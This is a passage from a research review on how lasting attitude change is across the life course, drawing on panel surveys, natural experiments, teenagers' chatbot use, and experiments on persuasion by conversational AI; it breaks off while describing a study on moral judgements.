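They then set aside the fluctuation and error and calculated lasting change as a share of the remaining variance, which they call systematic variance. The median share was 9.4 percent. Half of the measures fell between 5.3 and 13.9 percent, and the highest was 26 percent. The newest version of *Quantifying the Importance of Change*, which covers 610 measures, also concludes that individual change is common but explains only a small share of the systematic variance.

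The other nine-tenths cannot all be attributed to childhood, because it includes changes people made as adults before they joined the panel. If a woman changed her mind about abortion at 40 and joined at 60, her change counts as part of the stable differences between people. Edelmann and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that removing each person's last interview usually lowered the share due to change, so a panel that covered whole adult lives would probably give a higher figure than 9.4 percent.

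Even in panels lasting more than a decade, people's attitudes change only modestly, and on some subjects, including abortion and civil liberties, they hardly change at all. On these subjects, most of the differences between adults probably date from their early lives.

On more than 80 percent of the GSS questions, lasting change accounted for a smaller share of systematic variance among college graduates than among other people. College may make people's views firmer, or people with firmer views may be more likely to go to college. Either way, how open a cohort stays may depend partly on how its members spend their early adulthood.

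### When everyone moves together

All of these methods have trouble when nearly everyone's attitudes shift in the same direction, which is the kind of change that would matter most to a society.

A lasting change of mind does not raise φ if everyone changes by the same amount. For example, three people might rate their support for some practice at 2, 4 and 6 out of 10 in the first interview. A national debate then permanently raises everyone's support by two points, so they answer 4, 6 and 8 in the second and third interviews. Their first answers predict their third answers just as well as their second answers do, once the formula adds two points for everyone. That constant is part of the intercept, so it does not affect φ.

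Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge this limitation. It means that φ measures whether people changed places relative to one another. If everybody used an AI system that made them slightly more accepting of something, and the effect lasted, φ could stay at 0.5.

Edelmann and colleagues' measure includes a steady shift that everyone shares, but gives it little weight. Suppose everyone's view moved at an even pace by a third of a standard deviation over six years, with interviews at the beginning, middle and end. This would be a major change for a country, but if nobody changed in any other way, it would make up less than 2 percent of systematic variance, because people differ from one another far more than the average moves. Edelmann and colleagues note that a shift of just two percentage points in support for gay marriage can have huge consequences.

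The problem probably doesn't affect most of the GSS results. Vaisey and Kiley also tested a version of the settled model in which even the national average stays the same for four years, and it fitted acceptably in 83 percent of their tests. So on most questions there was probably no large common shift to miss. The problem is serious for the few subjects on which the whole country was moving.

#### Marijuana

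One such subject was the legalisation of marijuana. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating on this question and concluded that opinion had changed mainly through cohort replacement. Vaisey and Keskintürk (2024), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data to Understand Individual Belief Change*, give the answers of 2,148 people from the same panels. In all three interviews, 746 supported legalisation and 869 opposed it. The table shows the other 533.

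| | Switched to support | Switched to opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Switched in the second interview and kept the new answer | 115 | 65 |
| Switched in the second interview, then went back | 75 | 71 |
| Switched only in the third interview | 153 | 54 |

Of the 326 people who switched in the second interview, 180 (55 percent) kept their new answer, only a little more than the half expected if nobody had changed for good. But those who switched to support were more likely to keep their new answer (61 percent) than those who switched to opposition (48 percent). Among those who switched only in the third interview, almost three times as many moved to support as to opposition.

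As a result, the number of supporters among the 2,148 rose from 936 to 1,085, or from 44 to 51 percent, in four years. None of this rise can have come from turnover, because these were the same people throughout. National support kept growing until at least 2018, which suggests that the rise was not a passing mood. Kiley and Vaisey's conclusion about cohort replacement therefore looks wrong for marijuana. In their later study, at least one of the three panels showed updating on this question.

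Vaisey and Keskintürk tried to estimate how many people had really changed. They simulated panels under 2,100 scenarios, varying the share of people who changed, how far they moved and in which direction, and looked for the scenarios whose answers most resembled the real ones. In the closest match for marijuana, 25 percent of people became more favourable, by 0.9 standard deviations each. That share is far above the rates of persistent change that Kiley and Vaisey reported for any question. It includes people who became more favourable without crossing from no to yes, and it depends on the simulation's assumption that people who change do so once and for good.

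The simulations were much less conclusive for a question about whether abortion should be legal for any reason. Scenarios in which anywhere from 10 to 100 percent of people had changed matched the answers about equally well. National opinion was steady, and similar numbers of people seemed to be moving each way. Three interviews could not show whether a few people had changed a lot or many had changed a little.

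Identifying the individuals who had changed was even harder. In simulations based on the best scenario for the abortion question, a simple rule correctly identified only 21 percent of them. Studies that look for the causes of persuasion by comparing people who changed their minds with people who didn't may therefore put many people in the wrong group.

#### Same-sex marriage

Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, estimated that 51 percent of GSS panel members held a stable opinion for or against same-sex marriage, and 44 percent wavered without a lasting direction. About 5 percent changed sides for good, mostly from opposition to support.

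Five percent is a fairly typical figure. Kiley applied the same method to 544 questions from ten sets of panel data, and the estimate was below 5 percent for about half of them. More than 10 percent of people changed their minds for good on only 17 percent of the questions, and these were typically about prominent public issues.

But 5 percent is too low to explain the change in national opinion. Support for same-sex marriage in the GSS rose by ten points between 2010 and 2014, and turnover probably contributed about two of those points. Even if everyone who made a lasting change had moved towards support, they would have added only five points.

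The people who wavered may account for some of the difference. Kiley's method assumes that their chance of supporting same-sex marriage is the same in every interview. If that chance rose from, say, 39 to 49 percent, national support would rise by more than four points, but the method would not count any of these people as having made a lasting change.

This may also help explain why support could fall after 2022. Someone who has never held a firm opinion can follow a change in the public mood in either direction, and some people who said yes in 2014 may not have had a new, settled view. The GSS panels ended that year, so they can't show whether the people who later stopped supporting same-sex marriage were mostly those who had wavered before.

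### What stability in adulthood can show

Adults who keep the same views for years may be unwilling to change them, or they may have had no reason to. Panel studies done in ordinary times can't easily tell which. Vaisey and Kiley say that settled attitudes could still shift permanently if circumstances changed, although their results suggest that such circumstances are rare and mostly involve major public events.

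There is some evidence that people seldom have occasion to reconsider their opinions. In *What're You Talking About?* (2025), Keskintürk, Kiley and Vaisey asked 2,117 American adults how often they discussed the issues behind 88 GSS questions. Most people discussed most of the issues less than once or twice a year, and the most common answer was that they had not discussed an issue at all in the past year. Someone who never talks about a subject could keep the same opinion for decades without having to resist an argument against it.

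On the other hand, big changes in adults' own lives seem to have little effect on their politics. In *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (2024), Keskintürk used four household surveys from three countries to compare how 40 political attitudes developed among people who went through any of six changes in family and working life and people who didn't. He found no substantial effect at any age. This is evidence that new experiences alone are often not enough to change adults' political attitudes. It is weaker evidence about direct persuasion, because a new job or family role doesn't usually come with an argument about a particular political question.

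Adult panels also begin too late to show how people came to hold their views. The youngest GSS respondents are 18, so Kiley and Vaisey call for more surveys of children and adolescents. The National Study of Youth and Religion starts earlier and follows young Americans into adulthood. In *Religious Belief Alignment* (2022), Keskintürk used four rounds of its interviews and found that people changed their religious beliefs more slowly with each year of age. Their beliefs also became more closely connected, so that knowing one made it easier to predict the others.

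Both the impressionable years and the increasing persistence accounts would predict this, at least for religion. But the people in that study were still young when it ended, so it can't show how many of the beliefs they held at the end of their teens they will still hold at 50.

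## How lasting are influences from the formative years?

Researchers have studied whether people keep the outlook they had at twenty for life. They have compared how stable people's views are at different ages, followed a few groups for decades, and looked for cases in which a government, a war or a lottery changed what young people were exposed to. Most of this work concerns party loyalty and general political outlook, and much less concerns moral questions.

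### Stability at different ages

Krosnick and Alwin's 1989 study, *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, used panels of American voters interviewed in 1956–1960, 1972–1976, and 1980. If the youngest adults are the most open to change, their answers should agree least from one interview to the next. Careless answering would produce the same pattern, so Krosnick and Alwin fitted a model that separates changes in an attitude from random error in reporting it. The results supported the impressionable years account, in which openness drops steeply after early adulthood, and went against the increasing persistence account, in which it declines gradually throughout life.

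A study that began with American high school seniors and their parents in 1965 supports the same conclusion. In *The Persistence of the Past*, Jennings and Stoker (2001) report on 935 of the seniors, whom they reinterviewed 32 years later. According to Sears and Levy, in *Childhood and Adult Political Development*, the seniors' attitudes were at first much less stable than their parents'. By the time the seniors were in their thirties, their attitudes were as stable as their parents', and they stabilized little further after that. Since the same people's attitudes became more stable as they aged, the early difference was not a permanent trait of their cohort.

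The evidence on old age is harder to interpret. Krosnick and Alwin found that people aged 66 to 83 gave less consistent answers than middle-aged people, and attributed this to random error. But Sears and Levy cite later work by Alwin that corrected for such error and still found party loyalty less stable in old age. In a panel from 1972 to 1976, white Americans' racial prejudice was least stable among people under 30 and over 60, and the oldest group moved furthest in a liberal direction. One possible reason is that retirement changes people's work, homes and friends. If so, attitudes are stable in middle age partly because people's lives are settled.

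Young people may also change because of their circumstances rather than their age. They leave home, start jobs and meet new people, and a 50-year-old who did the same might change too. *Opening "Openness to Change"* tests this using the Watergate scandal, which people of every age lived through. With exposure held constant, young adults were still more sensitive to the event. Keskintürk similarly found that the killing of George Floyd had a lasting effect on young people's attitudes to the police but only a passing one on older people's. Both studies concern dramatic national events, though, and in the GSS panels most questions showed no consistent difference between younger and older adults.

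### Following people for decades

In the 1930s, Bennington was an experimental women's college in rural Vermont where most students came from wealthy conservative families and hardly any teachers were conservative. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb surveyed the students from 1935 to 1938. *Political Attitudes over the Lifespan* (Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb, 1991) reports that the women became more liberal as they moved through the college, whichever year they had entered. Of those with conservative parents, 60 percent stayed Republican, while 90 percent of those with liberal parents stayed liberal. The less conservative students were more likely to be leaders and to have close friends on campus, so a newcomer had social as well as intellectual reasons to move left.

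Newcomb returned to the women around 1960. A grant record on Grantome describes a plan for another round in the 1980s, to telephone the surviving graduates and reinterview about 400 of them. By then they were around seventy and had largely stayed liberal. In the 1984 presidential election, they preferred the Democrat, Walter Mondale, to Ronald Reagan by about three to one, while other college-educated women their age preferred Reagan by roughly the same margin.

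This is hard to interpret because of how the women lived in between. Newcomb found in the 1960s that those who had stayed liberal had mostly married liberal men and made liberal friends. College may have fixed their views for good, or they may have stayed liberal because they spent the following decades among people who agreed with them, in which case their views might have changed in different company. The study can't separate these explanations because the women chose their own husbands and friends.

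Studies of people who move partly test whether early influences last. Sears and Levy describe research in which adults' racial tolerance was more closely related to where they had lived in childhood and early adulthood than to where they lived later. In another study, people who moved to a congressional district dominated by the other party tended to shift towards that party, and those who moved early in adulthood shifted much more. These findings are better evidence that early surroundings themselves matter, since children don't choose where they grow up. They aren't decisive, because adults do choose where to move, and those who choose a district dominated by the other party may not much mind living among its supporters.

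In 1964 the Freedom Summer project recruited volunteers, most of them students, to register Black voters in Mississippi. McAdam (1989), in *The Biographical Consequences of Activism*, compared 212 people who went with 118 who applied but never turned up. The no-shows are an unusually good comparison group because their applications showed that they had been similar to the volunteers on many measures. About twenty years later, the volunteers were still more politically active than the no-shows, earned less, and had divorced more often. In the years just after the project, the most active volunteers were those who kept in touch with other volunteers. So even a single summer can have lasting effects, though perhaps because it changed whom the volunteers knew and what work they did. The no-shows may also have been less committed in ways their applications didn't record.

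#### Four decades of party loyalty

Sears and Funk (1999), in *Evidence of the Long-Term Persistence of Adults' Political Predispositions*, analysed questionnaires that 1,272 unusually intelligent Americans answered in 1940, 1950, 1960 and 1977, from about age 30 to retirement. They measured stability with correlations, which equal 1 if everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else and 0 if earlier answers don't help predict later ones. For party and ideology, the correlation was about 0.80 between one questionnaire and the next, and 0.65 over the full 37 years.

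Comparing the two figures suggests what kind of change took place. If every change had lasted, as in the active updating model, the correlation across three intervals would have been about 0.51 (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80). If people had only fluctuated around fixed baselines, it would have stayed at 0.80 however long the gap. The actual figure is about halfway between, so there was some lasting change and some return to earlier positions.

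| | Party | Ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Same position throughout | 59% | 42% |
| Moved away and came back | 6% | 12% |
| Ended somewhere else | 35% | 46% |

Nearly half of the people studied had a different ideology at retirement than at 30. Most of them had moved a short way in one direction, and few had crossed from one side to the other. That is still a lot of change if people's views are supposed to be settled by their mid-twenties.

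The study also found that an early attitude can start to matter decades later, when its subject becomes a political issue. The group answered questions about race in 1940, and over the next twenty years those answers became steadily less useful for predicting whether someone leaned left or right. But in 1977, after the civil rights movement had made race central to politics, the 1940 answers predicted people's politics slightly better than they had in 1940.

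Sears and Funk's panel begins too late to show when its members formed their views. It also covers a calm period for the party system, when few of them had much reason to switch. Research covered in PsyPost's *Contrary to popular belief, party identification remained remarkably stable amid Trump's rise* makes that second limitation look less serious. In three panels that together ran from 2011 to 2020, Americans' party identification barely moved, although the Republican Party changed a good deal.

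Correlations between people's earlier and later attitudes can remain high even when a whole cohort shifts in the same direction. The class of 1965 became more conservative on economic and social issues between 1973 and 1982, when prices rose fast and growth was poor. The shift was concentrated among the upwardly mobile. Members of the class were in their late twenties and thirties during this period, past the age at which openness falls according to the impressionable years account.

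### How much events weigh at each age

The most precise estimate of when people are open to influence comes from voting. *The Great Society, Reagan’s Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting* (Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach, 2021) uses surveys of how Americans voted for president. When white voters' choices were plotted by age, the curve rose and fell at different ages in each of the five elections from 2000 to 2016, but the curves lined up when plotted by year of birth. People born around 1952 leaned Democratic every time, and people born around 1941 and 1968 leaned Republican.

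To explain the pattern, they treat each voter as keeping a running tally of how well each party's presidents have done:

lasting lean = Ω × (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₐ*x*ₐ)

Here *a* is the voter's present age, and *x*ᵢ is the president's approval rating in the year the voter was *i* years old, minus 50, with the sign reversed if the president was a Democrat. A 45-year-old in 2012 was 14 in 1981, when Ronald Reagan's approval averaged 66 percent, so *x*₁₄ is +16, a push towards the Republicans. The weight of events at age *i* is *w*ᵢ, which the model estimates from the votes. Ω allows the whole tally to matter more for some racial and regional groups than for others. The model also includes separate effects for age and for each election.

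They fitted this model to 215,693 people born since 1937. The weight of political events is almost zero in early childhood, peaks between ages 14 and 24, and then declines to zero at around 60. Events at 18 count for nearly three times as much as events later in life, so it could take two or three years of an equally unpopular president in middle age to cancel out one year of a popular president at 18. By 40, a generation's preferred party is more or less fixed.

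This curve peaks where the impressionable years account predicts, but then declines gradually, which looks more like increasing persistence. It clearly contradicts the lifelong openness account, at least for presidential voting.

The model avoids the identification problem by replacing birth year with a measured cause. Its results therefore depend on approval ratings being a good summary of the events that shaped voters, and on the weights being the same for people born in 1940 and 1990. Because the model tracks groups of voters, it can't show why the early years matter so much. Events may affect young people more deeply, or young people may adopt a party at 18 and then choose friends, newspapers and a spouse to match.

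Ghitza and colleagues checked whether young people also swing more in response to the election at hand. They found no clear difference between 18-year-olds and 70-year-olds among Southern whites or minorities. Among other white voters, the 18-year-olds' swing was at most 40 percent larger. If that is right, young people differ from older people more in how much of their reaction lasts than in how strongly they react.

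The tally explains some groups much better than others. Among white voters outside the South, adding it to a model with only election and group effects raised the share of variation explained from 29 to 59 percent. Among minority voters, the share rose from 32 to 43 percent, and the lasting effect was less than half as large as for white voters. Ghitza and colleagues suggest this is because Black voters are so consistently Democratic that generations differ little, and because many immigrants spent their teens in another country.

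Early impressions could also wear off. White Americans born in 1952 were 9 to 14 when Presidents Kennedy and Johnson were most popular, yet those years gave them a Democratic lean that lasted into their forties. About 25 years of events that mostly favoured Republicans then brought them back to roughly neutral, but they remained 5 to 10 points more Democratic than people born in 1968, who had lived through many of the same later events but not the earlier ones.

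Ghitza and colleagues perhaps rely too much on generational turnover to explain the 2012 election. Among white voters aged 18 to 29, 55 percent chose Barack Obama in 2008, and 54 percent chose his Republican opponent four years later. Ghitza and colleagues attribute this shift to new voters who remembered Obama's mediocre approval ratings better than George W. Bush's poor ones. But only about a third of a twelve-year age group is replaced in four years. For replacement alone to raise the Republican share by nine points, the new voters would have had to be about 27 points more Republican than the people who turned 30. Some of the change probably came from the same people voting differently, since 2008 was an unusually good year for Democrats in nearly every cohort.

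The weights may not hold in the future either. The same team applied the model again in *A Generational Voting Model for Forecasting the 2020 American Presidential Election* (Auerbach, Ghitza and Gelman, 2020) and concluded that extreme polarisation raises new questions about whether generations are still comparable. If approval depends mainly on party, a president's ratings reveal less about how events affected young people.

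### Exposure that young people did not choose

In all the studies so far, people may have chosen their own influences. American students, for example, prefer colleges where other students share their politics. Researchers can rule out such selection if something outside young people's control determined who was exposed to an influence.

#### Classrooms in China and India

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school textbooks in some provinces earlier than in others. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed students at Peking University, some of whom had used the old books and some the new. Two students from the same province might have had different books only because one started high school a year later. Comparing such pairs across provinces that switched in different years separates the effect of the textbooks from fixed differences between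 provinces and from nationwide trends.

Students who had used the new textbooks viewed China's system of government more favourably, were more sceptical of free markets, and had different views of democracy. Government documents show that officials wanted these changes. The evidence on behaviour was mixed. The respondents were still undergraduates, so the study covers only the first few years after school. They also still lived under the government that had approved the textbooks, and some may have been repeating what they had learned for exams.

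*Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes* (Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in 314 schools in the Indian state of Haryana. In randomly chosen schools, boys and girls took part in classroom discussions about gender equality for about two years. Their attitudes became 0.18 standard deviations more egalitarian than those of students in the other schools, which amounts to changing 16 percent of the answers that would otherwise have been unfavourable to equality. The effect was still there two years after the programme ended.

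If opinion in a group follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.18 standard deviations raises support for a view from 50 to about 57 percent. That is a useful result for about an hour of discussion a month, and because the schools were chosen at random, it is the strongest evidence here of cause and effect. But students knew which answers the programme favoured, and Dhar and colleagues found only weak evidence of change on two tests based on what students did rather than what they told an interviewer. Two years is also too short to show whether the students will keep these attitudes when they marry and have children.

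#### The Vietnam draft lottery

In 1969 the United States held a lottery that assigned numbers to birth dates to decide which young men it would call up to fight in Vietnam. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) studied men from the high school class of 1965 who were at risk of being drafted. It found that men with low numbers, who were likely to be called up, became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than those with safe numbers. They were also more likely to abandon the party they had identified with as teenagers. Traces of these differences remained in the 1990s.

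These men were about 22 at the time, so a loyalty they had learned at home could still change at that age. But the lottery gave them a strong personal reason to reconsider, which most people that age don't have.

#### Growing up under the Nazis

*Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used German surveys from 1996 and 2006, 51 and 61 years after the Nazi regime fell. People who had grown up under the regime were much more hostile to Jews than people born before or after them. They were also two to three times as likely as the population overall to be committed antisemites, meaning that they gave extreme answers to a whole set of questions.

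A steady effect of ageing can't explain this, because even older people, who had grown up before 1933, were less antisemitic. Antisemitism peaks in the cohorts that went through Nazi schools and the Hitler Youth. Those cohorts also lived through war and defeat as children, which might have affected them in other ways. But the increase in antisemitism among them was largest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914, and it is hard to see why war and defeat would have produced that pattern.

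Voigtländer and Voth describe the indoctrination as highly effective, which is true in comparison with other cohorts, but that doesn't mean most of those exposed remained committed antisemites. If 4 percent of a population gave extreme answers, a rate two to three times as high would be 8 to 12 percent. The exposed group's average views of Jews were also more negative, so the difference was not confined to extremists.

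#### East Germans after reunification

From 1949 to 1990, East Germans lived under a communist government and West Germans under a capitalist one. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) compared what the two groups said in 1997 and 2002 about how much the state should provide. East Germans wanted more from the state, even after allowing for their being poorer and having more to gain. The gap was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

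The gap between East and West Germans' views was also closing. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years. They attributed about a third of the convergence to generational turnover and about two-thirds to East Germans changing their minds.

Decades of adult life under the communist regime evidently shaped East Germans' views too, and life after the regime changed them again. If views depended only on the formative years, the gap should have been smaller among older East Germans, since someone born in 1920 was already 29 when the communist state was founded.

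The comparison has a serious weakness. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann 2020) shows that the two regions already differed before the Second World War, and that about a fifth of the East's population fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. The people who stayed were probably more comfortable with communism than those who left. The original size of the gap is therefore uncertain. This is a weaker objection to the finding that the gap narrowed, because prewar differences would not by themselves shrink between 1997 and 2002.

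#### Women who grew up without the vote

Until 1920, many American women could not vote. Sears and Levy describe a study by Firebaugh and Chen (1995) that compared turnout among women and men of the same cohorts, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both sexes equally. Women born before 1906, who had grown up before they had the right to vote, voted much less than men their age. Women born after 1925 voted just as much as men. The gap in the whole electorate closed only as the older women died, and was gone by the late 1980s. Growing up without the right to vote had a lifelong effect, long after the law had changed, though the effect was on a habit rather than a moral view.

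| Exposure | Years afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese textbooks | A few | More favourable views of the government |
| Indian classes on gender | 2 | An effect of similar size |
| Vietnam draft lottery | More than 20 | Traces |
| Nazi upbringing | 51 to 61 | Two to three times the usual share of committed antisemites |
| East German communism | 7 to 12 | A clear gap, but closing |
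| Growing up without the vote | Up to about 70 | Lower turnout, for life |

### Why some influences lasted and others faded

These cases differ in many ways at once, so no one can say exactly how much each condition contributes. They also probably make early influences seem to last more often than they do, because researchers tend to study periods they expect to have had a lasting effect. In *Political Generations in Developing Countries*, Tessler, Konold and Reif (2004) studied successive generations in Algeria and found that most of these generations had not been strongly affected by the circumstances of their youth.

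**Length of exposure** seems to matter, but less than one might expect. Older East Germans, who had lived under communism for forty years, differed most from West Germans. Yet Freedom Summer lasted only a few months, and its volunteers were still different two decades later. A short experience may have a lasting influence if it leads people into a different career or circle of friends.

**Agreement with family and local views** helped Nazi propaganda, which worked best where antisemitism was already common. At Bennington, a student with liberal parents was very unlikely to end up anything but liberal. But agreement isn't necessary. Many of the Bennington women moved away from their parents' views, and the Indian programme set out to change what most students had learned from the adults around them. In both cases the students had classmates who were hearing the same thing, so those who changed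 their minds were not alone.

**Continued reinforcement** has the most consistent support. Party loyalty is among the most durable political attitudes, and Sears and Funk point out that people use it again in every election. They conclude that early influences last when people hear enough about a subject to form a definite view and their later surroundings keep bringing it up. The husbands and friends of the Bennington women fit this description, as does the contact among Freedom Summer volunteers.

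Reinforcement can also start late. Jennings and Stoker (2004) found in *Social Trust and Civic Engagement across Time and Generations* that people who had joined many organisations in high school were hardly more involved than others in early adulthood. The difference grew as they approached middle age, when work and children gave them reasons to join again, so researchers who followed up only at age 25 would have concluded that the effect had disappeared.

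Contrary experience wore away the Democratic lean of people born in 1952 and East Germans' support for a larger state. Antisemitism was more durable, although West Germany banned Nazi propaganda and taught later cohorts about the Holocaust. This may be because East Germans dealt with a market economy every day after 1990, whereas so few Jews lived in post-war Germany that someone brought up to distrust them might never meet one. Attitudes may last longest when people rarely encounter anything in daily life that contradicts them, whether or not anyone argues against them.

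### How far this carries over to a new influence

Nazi Germany and East Germany controlled schools, youth groups and the press at the same time. These cases show how long an early influence can last, but they are a poor guide to how much a single new influence would change people in a society where parents, friends and the internet offer others. The Indian programme is a closer comparison for conversational AI because it added one influence to many, and its effect was modest. But the programme took place among classmates with a teacher present, whereas adolescents who talk to an AI system alone may lack the support of a group that is changing together, which seems to have mattered at Bennington.

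A school or a government also gives a whole cohort roughly the same message, so its effects appear as differences between people born a few years apart. An influence that pushed members of the same cohort in different directions would not show up this way.

The biggest difference may be that AI use can continue long after school. Textbooks and classroom programmes end when a student leaves, so any effect that remains years later has lasted without them. People who begin using an AI system at 14 may still be using one at 50. Their views could then stay the same because the system keeps reinforcing them, and nobody would know whether the early years had fixed those views until the system changed. None of the studies above covers a case quite like that. East Germany comes closest, and people's views there began to shift once the regime was gone.

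An institution's influence can also shrink as its ideas become available elsewhere. Higher Ed Dive reports research finding that, among Americans born in 1933, twice as many women as men became more liberal at college, possibly because it introduced women to ideas they would not otherwise have met. The difference between the sexes began to narrow with those born in 1944 and levelled off about two decades later. The Bennington women attended when college could still dramatically change a young woman's outlook, so their experience would poorly predict that of students even at the same college today.

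## AI in young people's lives and its measured effect on attitudes

In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 64 percent said they use AI chatbots and about 30 percent said they do so every day (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026). Surveys that include younger children give similar results. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), based on 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found in March 2026 that 67 percent had used a chatbot. Education Week (2026) reports the same share from a survey by Thorn, a child-safety organisation.

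Use is less common in the United Kingdom, where 56 percent of people aged 8 to 17 use some kind of AI, according to Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026). For *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues surveyed teenagers who had already tried a chatbot. In Brazil, 46 percent of them used one daily, compared with 36 percent in the United States and 20 percent in France.

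The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36 percent of 9-year-olds and 73 percent of 13-year-olds had used one. Children who had used AI the day before the survey had spent about an hour on it, whatever their age. People born since about 2010 are the first who could use chatbots throughout the years from 14 to 24, when political events have the most weight in Ghitza and colleagues' voting model.

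### Schoolwork, advice and company

Teenagers' main uses of chatbots include schoolwork, entertainment and looking things up. In the Pew survey, 54 percent had used a chatbot for schoolwork. By August 2026 the figure was 70 percent in a different survey, reported in Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026). Asking personal questions is less common but far from rare. The table gives results from Common Sense Media's March survey, which also covered whom children would turn to first.

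| | AI users who have used AI for this | All children who would ask a chatbot first | All children who would ask a trusted adult first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 85% | 23% | 58% |
| Health or body | 57% | 12% | 73% |
| Decisions about the future | 49% | 5% | 75% |
| Feelings or personal problems | 37% | 5% | 56% |

For most children, then, AI adds to the sources of advice they already have. In Bickham and colleagues' survey, too, more than half of the teenagers in each country had also asked parents or friends about the subjects on which they asked AI for advice. But daily users rely on AI more, and 27 percent of them would ask a chatbot first about a health question.

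Estimates of emotional use vary widely. In Pew's survey, 12 percent of teenagers said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's figure was 37 percent of AI users, or about 32 percent of all children. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds of them used AI both for schoolwork and for company or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Use may have grown between the surveys, but differences in wording probably explain more of the gap. For example, a student who anxiously asks a chatbot whether she will pass chemistry might report using AI when stressed, but not report using it for emotional support.

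Figures for companionship have the same problem. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) used a definition that included general tools such as ChatGPT, as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) notes, so its headline figure doesn't by itself show that friendship with AI is widespread. In Ofcom's research, 11 percent of British children had used AI as someone to talk to or as a friend.

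The headline results of these surveys don't show how often young people ask AI moral or political questions. The closest result in the Pew survey is that about one in five teenagers get news from chatbots. In Thorn's survey, 29 percent of children had sought guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic. Such conversations can easily include a moral question, such as whether to report a friend or stay with a boyfriend who lies. If AI influences young people's moral views, it may do so more through such advice than through arguments about politics.

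### Age limits

The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, the age at which American privacy law stops requiring a parent's consent to collect a child's data. Axios reported in July 2025 that OpenAI set its minimum at 13 and Anthropic at 18. According to the researcher Michael Robb, Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 after lawsuits alleging links to teenage suicides. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break.

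These limits don't keep most children away from AI. Many under-13s use chatbots, and three-quarters of the children in Common Sense Media's survey had used the AI summaries that appear in search results. Of those who use AI, 44 percent do so on a school computer or tablet. The rules also mainly cover privacy, safety and dependence, so a chatbot could follow them all and still favour one side of a moral question.

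### Experiments on policies and candidates

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk for a few minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. Researchers compare their ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on 76,977 British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. In the first of their three experiments, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by about 10 points, 41 percent more than a written message from the same model. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

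The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, while telling it to reframe the issue in moral terms worked worse than just telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If information persuades people, effects may be smaller on moral questions where the two sides agree on the facts, though the study didn't test this directly.

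Opinions about candidates moved less. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited over 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Kamala Harris supporters moved almost four points towards Donald Trump after about six minutes with a chatbot that supported him. Trump supporters moved 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a chatbot that supported her. Chatbots that agreed with a voter made little difference. About a third of the effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study. People had heard about both candidates for years, so the chatbots probably had less new information to offer than they would about an unfamiliar policy.

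*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the longest follow-up so far. It compared newer models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, on ten British policy issues. The models were more persuasive than every human group, but they lost their advantage when the researchers limited them to messages of human length at human speed. This again suggests that persuasion depends on the amount of information. Participants were also poor at telling which persuaders made false claims.

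In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the team asked participants for their views again, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14 percent of its original size. The debaters, canvassers and other human persuaders had initially moved opinion by 7.3 points, but that effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, the models raised far more money for charity than the canvassers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

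Hackenburg and colleagues' two studies together suggest that persuasion fades fast at first and then much more slowly. If people lost 60 percent of the remaining effect every month, practically nothing would be left after ten months. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and issues, and given the margin of error on the later figure, anywhere from about 3 to 26 percent of the effect may have survived. Still, the pattern fits the panel studies of adults, which found that most change is temporary and a small part lasts.

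### Experiments on moral judgements

Far fewer experiments concern moral views, and they are much smaller. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people with an average age of 23 through the University of Hong Kong. On a nine-point scale, participants rated how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral questions.

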